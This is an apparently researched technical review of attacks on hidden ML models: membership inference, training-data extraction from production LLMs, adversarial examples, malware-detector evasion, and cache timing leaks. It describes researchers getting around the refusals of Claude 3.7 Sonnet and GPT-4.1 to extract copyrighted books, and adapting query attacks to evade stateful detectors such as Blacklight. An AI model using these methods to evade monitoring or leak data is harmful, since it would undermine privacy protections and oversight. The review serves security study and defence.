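$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR is the share of training records that the attack flags and FPR is the share of other records that it flags. The Texas attack had an FPR of about 39%. If only one candidate in ten had been in the training data, its precision would have been about 20%.

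### Reference models

The leading attack on classifiers today is LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, from 2022. It works out what loss would be normal for the particular record in question:

1. The attacker trains many reference models on data like the provider's, some with the record and some without it. LiRA normally uses between 32 and 256 of them.
2. For each reference model, the attacker takes the probability of the correct answer and converts it to log-odds.
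3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the values from the models trained with the record, and another to the values from the models trained without it.
4. The attacker queries the provider's model and calculates how much likelier its value is under the first curve than under the second.

Suppose the hospital's model gives 98% to the correct diagnosis of an X-ray, which is a log-odds of 3.9. Reference models trained without that X-ray average 2.0, and those trained with it average 4.0, both with a standard deviation of 1. The hospital's value is about six times more likely if the X-ray was in the training data than if it wasn't. If one in ten candidate X-rays was in the training data, the probability that this one was rises from 10% to about 40%. For an easier X-ray, the reference models might average 3.9 without it and 4.1 with it, so the same 98% would be almost no evidence either way.

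LiRA does much better than the attack from 2017. On the Texas records, it found 33% of the training records while flagging only 0.1% of the others. Even if only one candidate in ten were in the training data, 97% of the records it flagged would be training records. But models trained on this dataset tend to overfit badly, doing much better on their training data than on new data. In two other experiments that Jebreel and colleagues reviewed, such models were right on 81% and 100% of their training records, but on only about 53% of new ones.

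### Are the attacks realistic?

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) repeated the attack on models trained as a careful company might train them. They used standard techniques to reduce overfitting, such as randomly altering the training images, and started from a public model in some experiments. They still assumed a strong attacker, with 256 reference models and data from the same source as the target's.

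The techniques against overfitting made LiRA much less effective without making the models less accurate. Starting from a public model weakened the attack further and improved accuracy. In many earlier evaluations, the attacker had also chosen the cut-off for flagging a record by looking at the target's own training data, which an outsider wouldn't have. When Jebreel and Sánchez set the cut-off from the reference models and assumed that at most one candidate in ten was a member, nearly perfect precision often fell substantially. When they retrained the target with a different random seed, the strictest version of the attack flagged largely different records.

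They also found that the attack's success closely tracks the ratio of the model's loss on new data to its loss on training data. A hospital could calculate this ratio in a few minutes, without training any reference models, and use it as a rough warning sign. But the ratio compares average losses, so individual patients may still be exposed even when it is low.

The critical review by Jebreel and colleagues, also from March 2026, sets five conditions an attack must meet to be a genuine threat. It applies them to 13 published attacks, in 61 combinations of attack and dataset.

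| Condition | Requirement | How many met it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive disclosure | The training data covers a whole population, and the attacker's prior knowledge points to a single confidential value | None of the datasets covers a whole population |
| No overfitting | Accuracy on training data is at most 10 points higher than on new data | 10 of the 37 combinations with enough information |
| Competitive model | Accuracy is within 5% of the best known | 12 of the 50 with enough information |
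| Reliable inference | Precision of at least 95% when one candidate in ten is a member | 16 of 61 |
| Feasible cost | At most one extra model to train, and a fairly simple attack | 5 of the 13 attacks |

No attack met all of the last four conditions at once. The review concludes that membership inference is a weak threat to privacy, and that defences against it are hard to justify if they reduce a model's accuracy.

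The first condition is the most debatable. Jebreel and colleagues argue that if the training data covers only part of a population, the person whose record seems to match can always say it was somebody else's. If the data covers everyone, as a national census does, membership is no secret. They call this the membership paradox. The argument works well for a record containing only age, postcode and sex, which many people share, but less well for a chest X-ray, because hardly anyone else has one that would match. Confirming that someone's scan was in a dataset of cancer patients reveals their cancer, even if the dataset covers only a small share of all patients. The review gives a similar example.

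Some of the other conditions are also strict. An insurer might act on a suspicion that is 80% likely to be right. Training 256 reference models is infeasible for a large language model but feasible for an X-ray classifier with 1.5 million weights. Most researchers tested overfitted models, but that doesn't show that the attacks would fail on better ones. The experiments by Jebreel and Sánchez are better evidence on that point, and they do suggest that the usual figures exaggerate the danger to a typical patient.

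### Pretraining data of language models

A large language model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Membership attacks on this text have mostly failed. According to the survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), they do no better than random guessing when researchers test them rigorously.

Some earlier papers reported an AUC of about 0.8, where 0.5 is random guessing. For examples that were definitely not in the training data, they used text written after the model's training ended. An attack could therefore score well by separating newer text from older text.

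These attacks didn't use reference models, because pretraining even one language model is expensive. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether the lack of reference models was why the attacks failed. They pretrained more than 4,000 models, each with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on web text and ran LiRA with 128 reference models per attack.

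LiRA did better than guessing, but not by much. When each model went through its training text once, LiRA's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, and it was 0.553 for the model with about a billion weights. Few attackers could afford the reference models needed to attack a frontier model this way, so an ordinary user would presumably do worse.

Texts were much more exposed when a model trained on them repeatedly. Hayes and colleagues trained one small model for one pass over a full dataset and another for two passes over half of it, so that both processed the same amount of text. The AUC was 0.620 with one pass and 0.744 with two. For a larger model, the AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes. Longer texts and texts that came late in training were also more exposed.

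### Why small fine-tuning sets are more exposed

Several features of fine-tuning make membership inference easier. The dataset is small, so each record has more influence on the model, and training usually goes over it several times. An attacker can also often get the original model from before fine-tuning and use it as a reference model instead of training one. The fine-tuning data may also be more sensitive, such as a company's emails or a hospital's letters.

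*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) compares the two models on the tokens that the fine-tuned model gets wrong. Both models usually give easy-to-predict tokens a high probability, so those tokens reveal little. But if a text was in the fine-tuning data, training has usually raised the probability of its harder tokens too, even where the model still ranks another token first.

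For every token that the fine-tuned model gets wrong, the attacker calculates the change in the log-probability of the correct token:

$$\delta_t = \ln p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x_t) - \ln p_{\text{original}}(x_t)$$

The score is the sum of all the increases divided by the sum of all the decreases. Here is a made-up text in which the model gets three tokens wrong:

| Correct token | Original probability | After fine-tuning | Change in log-probability |
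|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 4% | +1.39 |
| Second | 5% | 10% | +0.69 |
| Third | 20% | 15% | −0.29 |

The score is 2.08 / 0.29, or about 7. The attacker flags the text if the score is above a threshold chosen to keep false alarms rare.

The main experiments used 10,000 training texts of 128 tokens each. After GPT-2, a small model from 2019, had trained for three passes over encyclopedia articles, the attack found 66.3% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. The previous best attack found 17.5%. Ilić and colleagues kept the version of the model that did best on separate validation text, so gross overfitting doesn't explain the result.

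The fine-tuning method also matters. Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights, while LoRA keeps them fixed and trains a small set of new ones. The table shows how many training texts the attack found in a set of news articles, again with 1% false alarms.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 99.0% | 17.6% |

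LoRA doesn't always protect the data this well. On a different set of news texts, the attack found 46.7% of the training texts of a Llama 2 model fine-tuned with LoRA.

A user with prediction-only access can run this attack only if the interface returns the log-probability of every token in a text the user chooses. OpenAI's interface no longer does this, but the attack still threatens providers whose interfaces do, and anyone who publishes fine-tuned weights.

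### Would the weights help an attacker?

A user who sees only the confidence score can calculate the loss. Whether the weights contain further evidence that an example was in the training data depends on how training turns data into weights.

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, proved that under certain assumptions they don't. Training is partly random, so the same data can produce different weights. The proof assumes that the probability of ending up with the weights θ depends only on the total loss on the training records z₁, z₂ and so on:

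$$P(\theta \mid \text{training data}) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i} \ell(\theta, z_i)\right)$$

T is a number that is larger when training is more random. Now compare the case where z₁ was in the training data with the case where it wasn't. The other records contribute the same factor in both cases, so they cancel. What remains is the score

$$s = \frac{\tau(z_1) - \ell(\theta, z_1)}{T}$$

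where τ(z₁) is the typical loss on z₁ of models trained without it. If a share π of candidates are members, the probability that z₁ is one of them is

$$\sigma\left(s + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

averaged over the possible contents of the rest of the training data. For example, if the typical loss is 0.30, the actual loss is 0.05, T is 0.1 and one candidate in ten is a member, then s = 2.5 and the probability is about 58%.

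The score depends on the weights only through the loss on z₁, so an attacker who has the weights can't do better than a user who knows that loss and can estimate the typical loss. Most experiments at the time seemed to support this, and many researchers concluded they could concentrate on black-box attacks.

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, dispute the assumption about training. The assumption fits a method that takes ever smaller steps and adds carefully chosen noise. Most developers use stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates the gradient on a small random batch of records and moves the weights a step in the direction that lowers the loss. The steps don't shrink to nothing, and the final weights depend on the shape of the loss around them as well as its level.

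Under their own assumptions, Suri and colleagues derive an optimal test based on the score

$$\frac{\ell}{1+\mu} - \frac{1}{\eta}\,(I_1 + I_2 + I_3 + I_4)$$

where η is the step size and μ is a setting called momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Leaving out I₃ and I₄ made almost no difference in an experiment. The other two terms are approximately

$$I_1 \approx \frac{1}{n}\left\lVert H^{-1}\nabla \ell \right\rVert^2, \qquad I_2 \approx 2\,\big(H^{-1}\nabla L_0\big)\cdot\big(H^{-1}\nabla \ell\big)$$

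Here n is the number of records, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on the record in question, and ∇L₀ is the gradient of the loss on the rest of the training data. H is the Hessian, a table of how the gradient changes with each weight. Multiplying a gradient by the inverse of H estimates how far, and in which direction, the corresponding data would move the weights. I₁ measures how strongly the record moves the weights, and I₂ measures how well its effect lines up with that of the other records. Calculating I₁ and I₂ exactly requires the weights.

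The table compares the resulting white-box attack with LiRA, which used 127 reference models.

| Data | Model | AUC, LiRA | AUC, white-box | Training records found at 1% false alarms, LiRA | Same, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 32 hidden neurons | 0.644 | 0.703 | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| Digits, odd or even | Logistic regression | 0.568 | 0.542 | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| Pictures of clothing | 6 hidden neurons | 0.578 | 0.594 | 3.0% | 4.1% |

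Having the weights helped a lot on the shopping records, a little on the clothing, and not at all on the digits. These models are tiny because the Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, which would mean more than 2 trillion entries for an X-ray model with 1.5 million weights. An approximation that avoids storing the Hessian worked just as well on the small models.

The white-box attacker in this comparison also has the advantage of knowing every other record in the training data, and the attack gets much worse without that knowledge. To check whether this explained the gain, Suri and colleagues gave the same knowledge to a black-box attack, on a smaller set of shopping records. The black-box attack had an AUC of 0.737 and the white-box attack 0.791, so the weights seemed to add something. But ordinary LiRA reached 0.767 on the same data without knowing the other records. They recommend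 their method for auditing a model and don't claim it is a better attack.

*LeakBoost* (Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026), a newer white-box attack, works on larger image classifiers. It starts from random noise and adjusts it until it produces nearly the same internal values in the model as the image in question. It then runs an existing white-box test on the adjusted noise instead of the image. This raised the AUC from 0.53–0.62 to 0.81–0.88. The baseline was established white-box attacks, so the result doesn't settle how much the weights would add for someone who could otherwise run LiRA.

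Sablayrolles and colleagues' theorem therefore doesn't cover the way most people train models, but nobody has yet shown a large and consistent advantage from having the weights. Their main benefit may be to save the attacker the cost of training reference models. A provider that returns precise confidence scores shouldn't rely on hidden weights to prevent membership inference. (Hidden weights do block some other attacks, such as the reconstruction of images from a retrained model's weights.)

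### Extracting text from production models

In training-data extraction, the attacker gets the record from the model instead of needing to have it already, as membership inference requires. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tried this on four commercial models through interfaces that returned only text.

The researchers supplied the opening words of a book, asked the model to continue exactly as in the original, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied straight away. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers had to get around their refusals. The results below are for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

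| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

The shares count only passages of at least 100 words that match the book almost exactly and come in the right order. Matches that long are very unlikely to happen by chance. As a check, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue it.

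The settings differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank the companies' safeguards. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, and the researchers recovered more text when they restarted at each chapter. A refusal like this means the provider has blocked one way to extract the text, but the text may still be in the weights.

Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. They used 13 books that were old enough to be in the training data, most of them chosen because another model had memorised them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all the text of four books, two of which are still in copyright in the US. Extraction of *The Duchess War* failed at the first step with all four models. But even a small percentage can be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 produced is about 3,700 words.

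Famous books are probably the easiest training data to extract, because the web is full of copies and quotations. A letter that appeared once in the pretraining data is much safer. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training data, of which 713 were. They estimated that extracting even the easiest of these would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

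### Measuring the risk of extraction

*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) shows that passing a membership test does not guarantee that a model is safe from extraction, or the reverse. Membership inference depends on how much training raised the probability of a text, while extraction depends on how high that probability ended up.

How easily membership can be detected depends on how much a text's presence in the training data changes its probability, while how easily the text can be extracted depends on the probability itself. Suppose a model would complete a well-known sentence correctly 40% of the time without a particular copy of it in the training data, and 50% of the time with it. That small difference makes membership hard to detect, but the model still outputs the sentence half the time. Now suppose training raises the probability of a patient's record number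 from one in a trillion to one in a million. That increase could make membership easy to detect, but a user would still need about a million attempts to extract the number. Differential privacy limits how much a record can change the outputs, but it doesn't stop a model from outputting text it would have produced without that record.

Liu and colleagues propose measuring extraction risk by the number of attempts an attacker needs. A service is (*l*, *b*)-inextractable if extracting any protected run of *l* tokens takes at least 2ᵇ attempts on average. With *b* = 20, that is about a million attempts.

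To estimate b, they look at how the model ranks each correct token among all the possible next tokens. Many interfaces have settings that control how the model picks among its likeliest tokens. If the correct token ranks third, an attacker with ideal settings could make the model pick it about one time in three. For a whole passage with ranks r₁, r₂, …, r_l, the chance of success on one attempt is therefore at most

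$$\frac{1}{r_1} \times \frac{1}{r_2} \times \cdots \times \frac{1}{r_l}$$

If three tokens of a five-token passage rank first, one ranks second and one ranks fourth, the limit is 1/8, so b = 3. A real attacker wouldn't know the ranks in advance and would usually need more attempts. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic because one success can do permanent harm.

The experiments used models with public weights, so they don't show the risk for any particular commercial service. In a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on emails from the energy company Enron, repetitive boilerplate and unusual passages with few plausible continuations were especially easy to extract. Emails in the training data were generally only slightly easier to extract than emails outside it. Some text from outside the training data was also easy to extract, so a short match doesn't prove that a model trained on the text. This is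 a good reason for the 100-word minimum that Ahmed and colleagues used.

### Model inversion

In model inversion, the attacker searches for an input that makes the model as confident as possible in a chosen answer. The attacker might start with a blank image and keep each change that raises the probability of "pneumonia". Having the weights would make the search much faster.

Kravchik Taub and colleagues point out that the result is usually a typical example of the class, not a particular training record. The harm depends on what the classes are. If each class in a face-recognition model is one person, a typical example may look like that person. Inverting the hospital's model would at best give a generic picture of a lung with pneumonia.

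### Which leak would harm a patient?

The table applies these attacks to the hospital. The last row assumes the hospital has also fine-tuned a language model on its discharge letters to help doctors write new ones.

| Leak | What the attacker needs to begin with | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Membership in the pneumonia model's data | The patient's X-ray and diagnosis | That the patient had an X-ray at this hospital |
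| Membership in the data of a model trained only on cancer patients | The patient's record | That the patient had cancer |
| Inversion of the pneumonia model | Nothing about any patient | What pneumonia usually looks like |
| Extraction from the language model | Perhaps a name or the opening words of a letter | Anything in the letter |

The attacker has to know the diagnosis to test membership in the pneumonia model's data, because the loss depends on it. Membership in the cancer data reveals more, but an attacker who has the patient's full record will often already know about the cancer. The attack matters mainly when the attacker has only part of the record, such as a scan from before the diagnosis.

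Extraction could do the most harm, because the attacker may learn things they had no other way of knowing. The X-ray classifier can't leak this way, since it returns only a diagnosis and a percentage. A language model can return whole sentences from a letter, and fine-tuning on a few thousand letters would show the model each one several times. Most letters would probably be hard to extract, but an unusual letter about a patient with a rare disease might not be. The hospital can reduce the harm by removing names and other identifying details before training, which would also help if somebody stole the weights.

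## Can a user find inputs that a hidden model gets wrong?

A user can usually find inputs that a hidden model gets wrong. Against an ordinary image classifier, this may take only a few dozen queries. Hiding the weights slows the search and lets the provider try to detect it, but attackers have repeatedly evaded detection systems.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong but a person would still read it correctly. Suppose a clinic that uses the software firm's product earns more when a patient has pneumonia. It could alter healthy patients' X-rays, too slightly for a radiologist to notice, until the hospital's model reports pneumonia.

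### Why gradients make it easy

With the weights, an attacker can compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel at once. The fast gradient sign method then changes every pixel a little in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell\big)$$

Here x is the original image, ℓ is the loss on the correct answer, "sign" turns each number in the gradient into +1 or −1, and ε is the size of the change.

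Tiny changes add up because an image contains many numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image models, contains 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 numbers. Suppose a logistic regression on such images has weights that are all 0.001 or −0.001, and brightness runs from 0 to 1. Changing each number by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the log-odds reduces them by about 1.5, which turns a predicted probability of 78% into 44%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically move the log-odds by about 0.004. The attacker therefore needs to know which way to change each number.

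Computing the gradient requires the weights, so hiding them looked like a good defence. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) reports that all earlier attacks of this kind needed either the model's internals or its training data.

### Building the input on a surrogate

Papernot and colleagues worked around the lack of access to the hidden model's gradients by training a surrogate model on its answers. They used the surrogate's gradients to build adversarial examples, then sent those to the hidden model.

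The researchers first targeted MetaMind, an online deep-learning service. They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits, and the service trained a network on them and returned only labels. Then, acting as outsiders, they drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and generated variations of them until they had 6,400 labelled inputs. The surrogate trained on these inputs read only 67% of test digits correctly, but 78.72% of the adversarial examples built on it also fooled MetaMind's network. When they started from 150 standard test digits instead, 84.24% did. A model hosted by Amazon misread 96.19% of the adversarial examples, and one hosted by Google misread 88.94%.

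These attacks changed pixels by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The changes were easy to see, but people could still read the digits. An inaccurate surrogate was good enough, because it only has to change its answer at roughly the same inputs as the hidden model. In a test on traffic signs, a surrogate with 60% accuracy worked about as well as, or better than, two with 71%. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that adversarial examples also carry over between different types of model. If the hospital retrained a public model, the attacker can start with a surrogate that shares most of the hospital model's layers.

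The method is less reliable against large modern models. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* that its performance drops sharply when the surrogate and the target have different architectures. An attacker who can send more queries can instead search for inputs that the model gets wrong by querying the hidden model itself.

### Searching with queries

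If the interface returns confidence scores, a user can estimate the gradient by changing one number at a time:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{\ell(x + h e_i) - \ell(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

where h is a small step and e_i is a change to the i-th number only. This takes two queries per number, or 301,056 for the colour image. At Google's minimum price in 2016, one gradient would have cost about $150, and an attack may need many.

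Later methods use far fewer queries because they estimate the gradient only roughly. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that getting the signs right for the largest 20–30% of the gradient's components is enough to fool a model on over 70% of images. A method called NES changes all the pixels at once in random directions, measures the effect on the loss and averages the results. The Square attack alters random square patches and keeps the changes that help, without estimating a gradient.

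Labels alone make the search harder, since most small changes leave the label as it was. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that the attacker therefore has to work close to the decision boundary, where the label changes. HopSkipJump, a well-known attack, does this as follows:

1. Start from an image that the model already gets wrong. Move it towards the original by repeated halving until it sits right on the boundary.
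2. Send many small random variations of this boundary image. The labels show which variations fall on the wrong side, and averaging them gives the direction that leads away from the correct answer.
3. Take a step in that direction, halve the distance back towards the original, and repeat. Each round should end closer to the original image.

Newer attacks fix the direction first and ask how far they have to go. If f is the model's label, y is the correct one, and v is a list of +1s and −1s with one entry per number in the image, the distance to the boundary is

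$$g(v) = \min\{\, r > 0 : f(x + r v) \neq y \,\}$$

The attacker looks for the direction v with the smallest distance g to the boundary. The RayS attack flips the signs in v for half of the image at a time, then a quarter, then an eighth, and keeps each flip that brings the boundary nearer. ADBA saves queries by comparing two candidate directions without measuring either distance exactly. Liu and colleagues improved on both by choosing a better starting direction, based on the patterns in the image, and by flipping neighbouring pixels with the same sign together. Grouping the pixels leaves 6,000 to 20,000 groups to search instead of 150,000 separate numbers.

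The comparison used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with 200 images and changes of at most 0.05 per pixel. The table shows the share of images that each attack made the model mislabel.

| Attack | Within 100 queries | Within 1,000 | Within 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 15.0% | 20.5% | 23.0% |
| RayS | 25.0% | 89.5% | 97.5% |
| ADBA | 49.5% | 93.5% | 99.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | 66.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% |

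The new attack also worked on commercial image-labelling services, with the same limit on the changes. It succeeded on 100% of images at Imagga and Google, 90% at Baidu and 75% at Tencent. Successful attacks took about 20 queries on average.

Any wrong label counted as a success, which is fairly easy to achieve against a service with many similar labels. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that forcing a particular wrong answer is harder. The hospital's model has only two answers, though, so any wrong answer is the opposite diagnosis.

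### Training the model to resist

The main way to make a model itself harder to fool is adversarial training. The provider looks for the most damaging alteration of each training example and trains the model on that:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{x' \in \Delta(x)} \ell(\theta, x', y) \right]$$

where θ stands for the weights and Δ(x) is the set of alterations the provider wants to resist. Against adversarially trained image classifiers, the best version of Liu and colleagues' attack succeeded on 50.5% of full-size photos and 22.5% of small ones within 1,000 queries. This is a real improvement on an undefended model, but it doesn't depend on hiding the weights. A provider that publishes its model can use adversarial training too.

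*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and concluded that research on black-box evasion tends to assume more queries than real systems allow. This criticism applies less to attacks that need only 20 queries.

### Malware and spam filters

Malware makers have a reason to look for a detector's mistakes. They can't change a program as freely as an image, because it still has to run and do its damage, so they have to choose from a limited set of additions that don't break it.

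In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained a program to choose those additions and to decide when to query the detector. They trained it on a surrogate, then used it to attack seven research detectors for Android malware, which returned only labels. It evaded them with 78.8% of samples within 20 queries, using 7.4 queries on average. Samples that fooled the surrogate also fooled the detectors 43.3% of the time when sent without further changes.

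| How the surrogate differed from the detector | Evasion within 20 queries | Average queries | Evasion by transfer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training records only | 96.6% | 3.6 | 59.4% |
| Type of model | 87.4% | 5.8 | 44.7% |
| Features of the app that it reads | 78.8% | 7.6 | 42.5% |
| Type of model, features and training period | 73.0% | 8.5 | 41.3% |

Choosing the additions at random still had a 59.4% success rate, so these detectors were easy to fool. Adversarial training cut the success rate to below 17%, even for attackers with full access to the detector, but it protected less well when attackers had additions that the defender hadn't trained against.

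Results on real antivirus products are mixed. In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each of 11 products, and on average 83.78% of their malware samples evaded detection. Two general-purpose evasion methods achieved only 9.43% and 20.87%. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) likewise found that most of its top ten antivirus products resisted samples from existing generators, though some other products were highly vulnerable. The two papers are consistent if good products stop off-the-shelf attacks but not attacks designed for them.

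To prepare the tailored attack, Yang and colleagues made about 67 queries for each of roughly 100,000 malware samples, or nearly 7 million per product. This was possible because the products ran on the researchers' computer and set no limit on queries. A provider that answers every query on its own server might have noticed. The products combine learned models with fixed rules, and the tests covered only file scans, not the monitoring of programs as they run. The 83.78% figure therefore doesn't measure the chance that an attack on a protected computer would succeed.

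*A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) describes an older study in which adding a fairly small number of well-chosen words to blocked spam got about half of it past the filter.

*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) points out that some queries also have worse consequences for an attacker than others, although most attacks treat all queries alike. A fraudster who probes a bank's fraud detector may lose an account each time the detector catches a payment, so even 20 queries could use up many accounts.

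### Detecting runs of similar queries

An attacker who queries a hidden model to find inputs it gets wrong usually sends many nearly identical queries. *AdvQDet* (2024) calls this an inherent weakness of such attacks, and several defences exploit it. The provider stores a compact description of each query and compares every new query with the stored ones. If a new query is too similar to an earlier one, the provider rejects it or bans the account.

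An early detector compared queries only within each account. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, beat it on 98–100% of small photos by spreading each attack over 2 to 21 accounts. Blacklight, a later system, compares queries across all accounts and rejects similar ones instead of banning anyone. It stopped every standard attack that Feng and colleagues tried.

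But each rejection tells the attacker that two queries were too similar. Feng and colleagues used the first few rejections to estimate how different their queries had to be, then adjusted six existing attacks to stay just beyond that limit. Here are results for five of them against Blacklight on full-size photos:

| Attack | Output it needs | Success before adapting | Success after adapting | Average queries when successful |
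|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| Square | Scores | 0% | 84% | 173 |
| SurFree | Labels | 0% | 93% | 1,006 |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 0% | 50% | 27,620 |
| Boundary | Labels | 0% | 38% | 4,262 |

NES and HopSkipJump had to produce a particular wrong answer, which is harder than producing any wrong answer. Feng and colleagues estimated that the extra queries would cost an attacker $1 to $18. Making Blacklight stricter raised its false alarm rate on small photos from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

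Liu and colleagues evaded Blacklight with less effort by adding random noise to their queries. They fooled the model on 41–43% of images within 100 queries, and Blacklight detected none of the attacks. Without the noise, it detected over three-quarters of them.

False alarms are a bigger problem when honest queries resemble each other. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that earlier detectors are unreliable and easier to evade because they judge each query by its similarity to one past query. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) gave Blacklight 200 harmless sequences of camera stills, and it flagged 196. The hospital could expect similar false alarms, since chest X-rays look alike and a firm testing its product may well send the same scan many times.

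Lee and colleagues' own detector checks the model's confidence as well as the similarity of queries. It first collects runs of similar queries, using secret random settings that make the similarity limit harder to learn. It then flags a run only if the confidence scores show a pattern over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so confidence tends to drift during an attack, while it should vary without a pattern across harmless camera stills. The detector caught essentially all the standard attacks, with average false-alarm rates of 0% on small photos and 6% on full-size ones.

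Two of Feng and colleagues' adapted attacks, HopSkipJump and Boundary, also failed to beat it within 50,000 queries. But Lee and colleagues used only 20 images from each of two datasets, and these two attacks were the weakest in the table above. They also tested only the similarity check. The full detector could be easier to evade, because it needs a second sign before it flags anything. On full-size photos, it took up to 45 queries on average to identify an attack, so an attack that needs 20 would finish before it was caught.

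Detectors that look for repeated small changes to an input also miss most of an attacker's work when the attacker builds the input on a surrogate model, because the provider never receives those changes.

### Refusals by language models

A user of a language model may want output that the provider has trained the model to refuse. Zhou and colleagues treat refusal as a security promise by the provider that some users try to break. A provider that keeps the weights can support this promise by screening prompts and answers with separate filters, fixing failures for all users once it learns of them, and closing accounts. None of these measures would stop someone who had the weights. But users can still get past refusals through queries alone, as the researchers who extracted book text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did. Zhou and colleagues also found that researchers test defences on production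 services less than half as often as they test attacks, so there is better evidence that refusals can fail than about how well the added protections work in practice.

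## What can be learned from the service besides its predictions?

The speed of a reply and the size of its encrypted packets can reveal what another customer asked. These leaks mostly harm users. The provider's own secrets are more likely to leak through the filters around a model, or when the model runs on hardware that somebody else controls.

### Response times and shared caches

Suppose the hospital lets several clinics use its letter-writing model. When a language model reads a prompt, it computes lists of numbers for every token and uses them to process later tokens. If two prompts open with the same text, the lists for that part are the same, so the server can cache the lists and reuse them for the second prompt, which makes the second reply start sooner. If all the clinics share one cache, a clinic that gets a reply that starts unusually soon can infer that another clinic recently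 sent the same opening.

Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 for *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another then sent a prompt with the same first 95%. The researchers timed the first token of the reply, and compared 250 such times with 250 for completely new prompts. They found caching at 8 providers, 7 of which shared a cache between customers.

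The test also revealed part of the design of an OpenAI model that turns text into lists of numbers, though none of its weights. A server can reuse its cached work on the start of one text for another text with a different ending only if the model processes each token without using later ones. OpenAI's server did this, so the model is almost certainly a "decoder-only" transformer, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed.

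A prompt that the attacker can't already guess is harder to read. In principle, the attacker could try every possible next token and see which one speeds up the reply. But Gu and colleagues couldn't reliably detect one extra cached token, and they couldn't simply repeat the measurement, because each guess enters the cache too. They thought the attack might be easier with a known template, such as a standard letter with a gap for the patient's name.

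At least five providers made changes after hearing of these results. According to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), the underlying mistake was to label cached text by its content alone. If the label also includes the customer's identity, one customer's prompt can't match another customer's cached text.

This works only if the provider can tell its customers apart. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) repeated the test in late 2025 on three providers, both directly and through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many providers under its own accounts.

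| Provider | Two customers, direct access | Two customers, through OpenRouter | Through OpenRouter, each with their own provider account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found | Cache matches in 100% of tests | No sharing found |
| Fireworks | No sharing found | Sharing detected from timing | No sharing found |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | Cache matches in 4.8% of tests | No sharing found |

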